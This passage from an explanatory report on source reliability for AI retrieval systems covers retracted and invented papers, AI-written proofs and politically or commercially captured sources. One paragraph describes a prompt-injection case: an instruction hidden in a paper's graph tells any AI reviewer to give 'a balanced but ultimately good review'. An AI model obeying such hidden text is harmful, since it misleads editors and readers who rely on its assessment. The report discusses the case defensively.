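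It should also not tell users that computers can now solve such problems faster in practice. Szeider calculated that the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such an input.

Two other assumptions that Gasarch had called widely believed were disproved in the same month. One concerned the time needed to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. Trying every combination takes time proportional to n³, and a faster method reduces this to n². Researchers had assumed that no algorithm could have an exponent below 2, but Anthropic found one with an exponent of 1.9992. Gasarch suggests replacing the disproved assumptions with weaker ones, such as that no algorithm can have an exponent below 1.5, "at least until AI gives"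 one that does. The new assumptions may be true, but so far they have the same kind of support that the old ones had.

### Proofs that failed

A new proof deserves much more caution if it has not been checked by machine. On 6 October 2026, three weeks before the refutation, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A program that counted manuscripts would have treated them as three results supporting one another, although all three contained or relied on the same mistake.

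OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) within a day, but that share is not the collection's error rate. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expects people to find more errors. OpenAI had a commercial interest in all of these papers, including the one on 3-SAT, but a proof checker gives the same result regardless of who wrote the proof.

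Peer review does not provide the same protection. A paper in the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed to prove that solving SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, essentially requires trying every possibility. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, argue that the proof depends on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. They called for the journal to withdraw the paper, according to Computational Complexity (2025), which also links to the authors' reply. The paper would have done well under a careless version of either test because it had passed peer review and its conclusion implied that P is not equal to NP. Most experts already believe that P is not equal to NP, but their belief is not evidence that this proof works.

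An accepted error can also discourage people from looking for the truth. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. An AI system helped to find the object 30 years later, so mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. The paper may be one reason nobody found the object sooner. A retrieval system that suppressed every challenge to an accepted result would add to this effect.

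Even specialists take some proofs on trust. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he assumes a new proof is wrong until he is convinced otherwise. But he admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and relied on their authors and on others who had presumably read them. Acceptance by hundreds of mathematicians may therefore depend on careful reading by only a few. A system that reports a mathematical result should distinguish between proofs that a computer has checked, proofs that named experts have read, and proofs that experts only cite.

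### Retracted and invented papers

A retracted paper is harder to detect than a fringe web page because it was once an ordinary part of the literature. It still has its journal's name, its tables and its margins of error, and copies often circulate without the retraction notice.

Language models are poor at recognising retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified the article as not retracted in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B in 88%. When the models correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. They seldom made the opposite mistake. Among 34,070 valid articles, Thelwall found 55 false claims of retraction when he supplied the full text and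 28 when he supplied only the title and abstract.

These models were working offline, and a retraction may be more recent than a model's training. That excuses the models, but it doesn't help a user who receives the answer. Other tests looked at what models do with the papers:

- Researchers asked ChatGPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or the concerns, according to *Dead Science Walking* (2026).
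- *Dead Science Walking* also cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells in their answers.
- Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher, and his colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. It referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

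OpenAI and its competitors have replaced most of these models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The remedy for any model is to have a retrieval program check every paper against a database of retractions before passing the text to the model. This is much more dependable than relying on what the model learned in training.

*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for measuring whether a system gets this right:

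score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all papers cited as support)

If an answer cites ten papers as support and one is retracted, it scores 0.9. If it cites none, the formula divides by 1 to avoid dividing by zero. An answer loses nothing for openly discussing a retraction. Most papers are sound, so nearly every system will score well on ordinary questions, and an operator should test subjects in which fraud is common. The score also treats all citations equally, so an answer whose whole conclusion depends on a retracted paper still scores 0.9 if it cites nine unretracted papers for background facts.

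Invented papers are a newer problem. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 of those from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. The timing suggests that language models invented many of these references, but doesn't prove it. Once a fake reference appears in a journal article, another model may retrieve the article and repeat the reference as genuine.

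Before it is retracted, a fraudulent study can appear to meet nearly every reliability factor, because researchers can falsely report a control group, a small margin of error and a standard protocol. An invented reference appears to meet only the peer review factor, because it names a real journal. Replication by an independent team is hard to fake in either case, so a program should give that factor the most weight when a surprising result comes from a single paper.

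Frequent citation can be mistaken for general acceptance. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning, and other papers cited it hundreds of times before it was retracted, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Some authors also try to get good reviews by hiding instructions in their papers. Retraction Watch describes a paper with an instruction for any AI reviewer to give "a balanced but ultimately good review", written in tiny text coloured to match a graph. This is a form of prompt injection, so a program that uses a language model to score papers should remove hidden text first.

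It is easy to look up whether a paper has been retracted or flagged, but the result needs interpretation. The American Psychological Association's journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* retracted a survey on AI and confidence at work because its author would not share the data. That is a good reason not to rely on the survey, but it doesn't show that the findings are false. *Science* attached a warning, called an expression of concern, to a prize-winning study of whether a chatbot can talk people out of conspiracy theories. The authors had found inconsistencies in their data, and they say a reanalysis supports the original findings. A system should not use the survey as support, but it could still cite the chatbot study if it includes the warning.

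The lookup must also cover papers that depend on the retracted one. A systematic review may have pooled a fraudulent trial with eight sound ones, and the review will stay in good standing after the journal retracts the trial. The program can check the review's reference list, flag the retracted trial and search for a corrected version of the review. If it finds none, the answer should state that the review's estimate includes a retracted study.

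## Political and commercial capture of trusted collections

A trusted source is captured when a party with an interest in its content controls it while the source keeps its name and standing. Possible cases include political appointees rewriting a health agency's page and a company helping to write a review that appears under professors' names. Journals publish retraction notices that a program can look up, but nobody issues a notice in these cases.

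### How capture differs from other failures

In a captured source, the people who change the content have the authority to do so, or have help from those who do, so the owner may not want to restore the old content. This distinguishes capture from error, staleness and tampering. An agency that misprints a dose has made an honest error, and it will normally correct the page once someone points this out. The Icelandic archive of articles on the European Union had gone stale because its writers stopped in 2013. If an intruder tampers with a company wiki, the owner will want the old text back.

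Some otherwise sensible protections fail when an agency is captured. The agency still publishes on its own web domain, so checking the domain won't reveal the change, and models that favour government sources will continue to favour it.

A captured source may still be right, since a company can benefit from a true statement about its product. Influence is much more common than control, because every expert body has funders, and its members have opinions. To establish capture, a critic has to show that someone stood to benefit from the content, controlled it, and changed it as a result. The last point is usually hardest to prove, because outsiders seldom know what the source would otherwise have published.

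### The judges' manual

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, the guide that explains *Frye* and *Daubert* to American judges, has attracted two opposite accusations of capture. The National Academies produce it with the Federal Judicial Center. The fourth edition, published in December 2025, was the first to include a chapter on climate science. Jessica Wentz, a lawyer at Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, and Radley Horton, a Columbia climate scientist, wrote the chapter.

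According to the National Academies version of the chapter, courts can use climate science to assess whether someone contributed to a harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and what the law requires of a defendant. Those questions matter in nearly two dozen lawsuits that could cost fossil fuel companies billions of dollars.

On 29 January 2026, West Virginia Attorney General McCuskey (2026) and 26 other Republican attorneys general asked the Federal Judicial Center to withdraw the chapter. They complained that it applauded climate lawsuits and treated disputed positions as settled, such as the statement that humans have "unequivocally warmed the climate". The chapter relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research, and did not cite the experts behind a 2025 Energy Department report that questioned mainstream findings.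 The attorneys general had a stake in the matter, since they acknowledged bringing some of the cases the chapter discussed.

On 2 February, 22 of them urged congressional committees to investigate the Center and potentially cut its funding. Four days later its director, Judge Robin Rosenberg (2026), replied in a single sentence that the Center had omitted the chapter, without giving a reason. In a second letter, Rosenberg (2026) described how a committee of judges and scientists had chosen the manual's topics, with input from more than 1,000 federal judges, and had checked that each chapter was accurate and objective. She did not explain why the Center had omitted a chapter that had passed these checks.

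Wentz and Horton (2026), in *Authors’ Defense of the “Reference Guide on Climate Science”*, reply that the only finding they presented as settled was that humans are causing climate change. They took it from the IPCC and the US government's own climate assessment. They took no position on whether climate change had caused any particular injury. They point out that five people with contrarian views wrote the Energy Department report, and that nobody peer reviewed it before publication. On 30 January a federal judge found that the administration had broken the law when it formed the group in secret.

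The attorneys general also objected to Wentz and Horton's suggestion that judges applying *Daubert* consider whether an expert's methods or findings agree with the IPCC's. Wentz and Horton have the stronger argument here, because general acceptance is one of the five *Daubert* factors and they offered agreement with the IPCC as one consideration among several.

Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos (2026) that giving space to the chapter's opponents is like giving equal time to people who believe the Earth is flat. The comparison is fair for the claim that humans are warming the planet, but much less so for the newer question of how much of one flood's damage a court can trace to one company's emissions.

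The Academies kept the chapter on their website after the Center removed it. In February, 21 attorneys general sent them a letter demanding that they remove it too and noting that the federal government supplies over $200 million of their budget, more than any other source (Montana Department of Justice, 2026). In July, President Trump ordered officials to examine that funding, according to *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026).

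On 7 August the Academies took the chapter down. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announces an independent review of how the institution produced the chapter, not of "the validity of climate science". Clark reports that a spokesperson expected the review to finish by the fall and that the Academies did not name the reviewers.

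### A contributor the readers didn't know about

Better evidence for the critics emerged after the withdrawal. Michael Burger, the Sabin Center's executive director, also works with Sher Edling, the law firm leading most of the climate suits. Wentz and Horton had thanked him in the chapter for "insights and helpful feedback". In April the House Judiciary Committee (2026) suggested that he might have ghostwritten parts of the chapter.

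On 30 September the committee's staff released emails, which Pielke (2026), a critic of the chapter, describes in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*. In December 2022 the Academies invited Burger to write the chapter and pointed him to a 2020 law review article he had written with Wentz and Horton. He disclosed his work on climate lawsuits. In March 2023 the committee overseeing the manual decided that he should not be an author but kept his two colleagues. Burger still contributed, in his own words, "behind the scenes".

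Pielke calls this ghost authorship. He calculates that more than 40% of the text in the sections on extreme weather came from the 2020 article, word for word or lightly reworded. The Oversight Project, another critic, ran software over the whole chapter and found 33% similarity overall, according to The Daily Signal's *How Left-Wing Climate Plaintiffs Have Hijacked the Federal Judiciary*. Neither figure shows how much Burger wrote, because Wentz and Horton co-authored the article and may have reused their own sentences. The chapter acknowledged in a footnote that it drew on the article.

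The emails are more damaging than the percentages. The committee thought Burger's conflict of interest was serious enough to bar him as an author, yet judges who read the chapter could not learn that he had kept working on it or that he had a stake in the lawsuits. Wentz and Horton do not discuss his role in their defence, and ProPublica reports that he declined to comment.

This was a serious failure of disclosure, but probably not capture, because Burger influenced the text while the named authors and the committee controlled it. The evidence for the opposite accusation, that Republican officials captured the manual by forcing the chapter out, is also incomplete. Those officials had an interest in the outcome, and threats to funding came before both withdrawals, but neither institution has said that it acted because of the threats. Democratic members of Congress, in a letter from the Office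 of Senator Wyden (2026), called the Center's decision censorship. They may be right, but outsiders can't tell because Rosenberg hasn't given her reasons.

Neither accusation changes what a retrieval system should tell a user about the cause of global warming. The claim that human activity causes it passes the general-acceptance test without the manual, because the IPCC and the main American scientific bodies accept it. The claim also passes the reliability-factor test, because many separate measurements support it and none of them depend on Burger.

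The tests are harder to satisfy for event attribution, which estimates how far climate change contributed to a particular storm or heatwave. The Ninth Circuit asks whether experts did their research independently of litigation, but the attorneys general's letter to the Academies quotes Friederike Otto, a leading researcher, as saying that event attribution was "originally suggested with the courts in mind". Under *Daubert*, that origin is a reason to ask for other support, but it does not automatically exclude the research. Wentz and Horton offer some support by explaining that these studies use the same climate models as other climate research. A system should therefore assess each estimate in the attribution studies themselves before relying on the chapter's summary.

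After the withdrawal, a program that reads only the current manual will find no guide to climate science and might take this as a sign that the Center rejected the science. Wentz warns of a similar inference in Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026), where she says climate sceptics could cite the removal as evidence of a real debate about whether humans are responsible for climate change. The Center has published no scientific objection to the chapter, so the program should record that the manual no longer covers the subject.

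### Vaccines and autism at the CDC

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had long told parents that studies show no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025, it rewrote its web page on the subject to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, saying that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The agency justified the change by citing a law on the quality of federal information.

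Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said he had ordered the rewrite. He had promoted the idea of a link for years before taking office. The American Academy of Pediatrics and several autism organisations rejected the new wording, citing decades of research.

This case fits the definition of capture better than the manual does. Kennedy was known to be committed to one answer, had authority over the agency, and ordered the change to the text. The CDC's name, domain and high search ranking stayed the same.

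The page made one reasonable point, that researchers have studied the measles vaccine more thoroughly than some vaccines that babies receive in their first months. But no study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so "not ruled out" will always be true. Suppose 30 in 1,000 unvaccinated children have autism, and a large study's margin of error excludes any increase above 5%. Vaccines could then cause at most 1.5 extra cases per 1,000 children (30 × 0.05). A larger study might reduce that limit to 0.5, but no study could reduce it to zero. By the same reasoning, an agency could refuse to say that any food, including bread, does not cause autism.

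The rewritten claim does poorly under the reliability-factor test because the CDC had no new study showing harm. Under general acceptance, the result depends on whose positions the operator counts. If the operator counts only the CDC, the accepted answer changes as soon as the agency changes its position. If the operator also counts paediatric societies and health agencies in other countries, the answer stays the same because only the CDC disagrees with it.

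Because of an agreement with a senator, the CDC also kept the page's old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk, above new text that contradicts it. Retrieval software that splits pages into chunks could separate the heading from that text, and two systems could then quote the same page for opposite claims. The CDC amended the page again in July 2026, so a citation to it is of little use without a date.

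Models' preference for government sources might apply to this page, although what they learned about vaccines in training could outweigh it. An operator can test its own system by asking the same questions with the old and new versions of the page while keeping the other documents unchanged. If the answer on autism changes, the system is relying too heavily on the agency's name.

A 2026 dispute over the childhood vaccine schedule calls for a different approach. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that, after a legal setback, Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space out the rest. If a user asks what the federal government recommends, the official document is the best source, whatever its scientific merit, and a rule that banned every captured source would get this question wrong.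 If a parent asks which vaccines a child needs, the system should also give medical societies' recommendations and explain where and why they differ.

### A safety review with hidden help

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. The named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under expected conditions of use.

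In 2017 lawyers for people who blamed Roundup for their cancers released internal Monsanto emails. In one, a Monsanto scientist proposed that company staff write a new paper for outside experts to edit and sign, and recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way. Monsanto denied that its employees had ghostwritten the review.

The journal retracted the paper in late 2025. The editor's concerns included the company's apparent undisclosed role in writing it and possible payments to the authors. He also objected that the paper based its conclusion about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed at the time.

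By then the review had spread widely. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes traced its influence and found that it was among the most cited papers on glyphosate and that government documents and Wikipedia articles had also cited it. Researchers continued to cite it after the emails became public. Oreskes is not neutral in disputes between companies and their critics. The attorneys general point out in their letter to the Academies that she filed an expert declaration in Honolulu's suit against oil companies. But her finding doesn't depend on her neutrality, because anyone can repeat a count of citations.

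The general-acceptance test would have admitted the review for 25 years, and each new citation would have made it look better accepted. The reliability-factor test would have done somewhat better, because a careful reader in 2000 could see from the reference list that important studies were unpublished and lower the review's score for open data and replication. Before 2017, neither test could have revealed the company's part in the writing. For the next eight years, a program that checked only for retractions would have found nothing wrong, even though the emails were public.

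Given the retraction, a system should check how much a regulator's report relied on the review before counting the report as separate support. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer, and other studies bear on that question.

### A source list drawn up by the state

Governments can also control which sources count as trustworthy. In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued a list of 1,358 organisations whose news other Chinese websites may republish. The previous list, from 2016, had included Caixin, a financial news group with a strong record of investigative reporting, but the 2021 list left it out.

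A 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee tells AI developers not to collect training data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The listed harms begin with violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting people to subvert state power. A developer who sampled 100 articles from a news site and found six in this category would have to reject the whole site, even if all six were true and the other 94 were harmless. The rule applies to training data, but a retrieval system that used the resulting model would inherit the model's gaps.

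The 2021 list is openly a government document, so someone who knows its origin can allow for the government's interest. The danger is that a developer elsewhere will copy the list, or a collection built from it, and treat it as a measure of reliability. A general-acceptance program would then count agreement among hundreds of outlets that answer to one authority as if they had reached their views independently. Under the reliability-factor test, an operator would ask how often each outlet had been wrong and whether it had issued corrections, neither of which can be inferred from official permission to republish it.

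The listed outlets are still useful. They may be accurate on train timetables and company results, and they are the best evidence of what the government wants the public to hear. But their agreement is weak evidence on any subject where the government punishes disagreement.

### Four defences

The following table compares how four defences would work in these cases.

| Defence | Judges' manual | CDC page | Glyphosate review | State list |
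|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent bodies | Preserves the finding on human-caused warming | Preserves the finding of no link | Weak if the bodies all relied on the review | Works only with bodies outside the state's control |
| Dated copies | Preserve the chapter | Preserve the earlier page | No help, because the text never changed | Show which outlets the regulator dropped |
| Alerts for a reversal without new evidence | Would flag the chapter's removal | Would flag the rewrite | No help | Would flag Caixin's removal |
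| Disclosure of funding and contributors | Would have revealed Burger's role | Little help, because the control was open | Would have revealed Monsanto's role | Little help |

Dated copies and alerts address changes in a source, while disclosure addresses hidden interests it had from the start. Consulting several bodies helps with both problems, but only if those bodies are independent of one another.

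Establishing that sources are independent takes work, because someone has to keep track of who funds and appoints whom. The National Academies are not part of the executive branch, but the federal government is their largest funder and has threatened to stop paying, so a program that counts them and the CDC as two separate sources may overstate their independence. On a question where the administration has taken a side, an operator should want at least one body with a different funder, preferably in another country. Foreign bodies can be a poor guide to practical advice, though, since a country with less hepatitis B may reasonably vaccinate on a different schedule.

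Dated copies cost little to store. After the Academies removed the climate chapter, Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* (2026) described the chapter from a copy on the Internet Archive. RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, also hosts the text of Wentz and Horton's *Reference Guide on Climate Science*. But an old copy may preserve a mistake that its publisher had good reason to remove. Relying on old copies also favours whoever influenced the first version, so a system that simply restored the chapter would also restore Burger's undisclosed contribution. If the system uses a withdrawn text, it should give the date of withdrawal and any reason the publisher offered.

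Alerts for unexplained reversals need human reviewers. Suppose an operator watches 20,000 pages from trusted bodies, and 200 of them reverse a conclusion in a year, 190 with new evidence and 10 without. If a program flags 9 of the 10 unexplained reversals and wrongly flags 19 (10%) of the other 190, reviewers will receive a manageable 28 alerts, about one every two weeks. If it flagged every edit, they would receive thousands and soon stop reading them.

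The program also has to assess the cited evidence, because an agency can add a footnote to a change whether or not the change is justified. It should check whether the cited work supports the change and is newer than the previous version of the page. An older study may still justify a correction if the agency had overlooked it, so an alert should lead to a review before anyone lowers the source's standing.

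Disclosure is the easiest defence for an operator to use, since a program can read a funding statement in seconds, but it depends on people telling the truth. If a system lowers the score of every author who declares an interest, authors who conceal their interests will rank higher than honest ones. The penalty for an interest that someone else uncovers should therefore be much larger than the penalty for one the author declared.

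Institutions also face a drawback, because people may speak less freely about a colleague's conflicts of interest if outsiders will read the discussion. In a dispute over a separate climate report, Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, demanded the National Academies' internal communications about conflicts of interest. The Academies had withheld them as privileged and also cited the First Amendment. Comer complained that the Academies had kept one scientist off the writing panel because of her potential bias, then chosen her as a peer reviewer. That choice deserves an explanation, which the Academies could probably give without publishing every email.

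### Who decides that a source is captured

Everyone who might judge whether the manual was captured has a stake in the outcome. The Academies announced an independent review, but they are in effect arranging a review of their own conduct. Comer predicted a "performative whitewashing". His committee is no more neutral, since he calls federal climate rules part of an "ideologically driven climate agenda" and has threatened to compel the Academies to hand over documents. The scientific societies that asked for the chapter's return have also taken a side. An AI company that wants government contracts might be tempted to believe whichever side is in power.

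Both sides also appeal to the same values. The attorneys general asked for impartiality, the CDC invoked the quality of information, and the defenders of the climate chapter asked for freedom from partisan pressure. A program that searched their language for signs of bias would therefore reveal very little.

An operator can mostly avoid ruling on whether an institution is captured. It can instead respond to events that people on both sides can check:

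- A publisher reverses or withdraws a factual claim without giving new evidence.
- An interested person or company contributed to a document without the publisher telling readers.
- A body departs from comparable bodies in other countries without data to explain the difference.

After any of these events, the system could no longer rely on the source alone for the affected subject. It would need support from a body with different funders and leaders, and it would tell the reader about the change. The manual's chapter on statistics and the CDC's flu counts would keep their standing unless someone found a similar problem there. A mistaken alert does less harm under this rule than it would if the system blacklisted the whole institution.

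The operator should write these conditions down before a dispute begins and apply them whichever party benefits. The climate chapter would have triggered two alerts under these conditions, first for its unexplained removal and later for Burger's undisclosed role. The CDC's page would also have triggered two, one for the reversal and another because it differed from other countries' agencies. People outside the operator should hear appeals, as they would for an approved source list.

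The rule should also let a source regain its standing. If the Academies' reviewers publish who wrote and edited each part of the climate chapter, and experts with no role in the lawsuits check the sections Burger worked on, the operator could readmit the corrected chapter. If the CDC produces a sound study showing that an infant vaccine raises the risk of autism, the system should report that study, even though the agency's earlier rewrite gave good reason to distrust it.

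Small changes that don't reverse a conclusion are harder to catch. An agency might stop collecting certain data, drop an outside adviser or leave a page unrevised for years, and each decision could have an innocent explanation. Once a year, an operator could compare the agency's coverage with that of similar bodies and look for subjects that have disappeared. This would take experts' time, and they could still disagree about whether a subject was dropped because of political pressure or a smaller budget.
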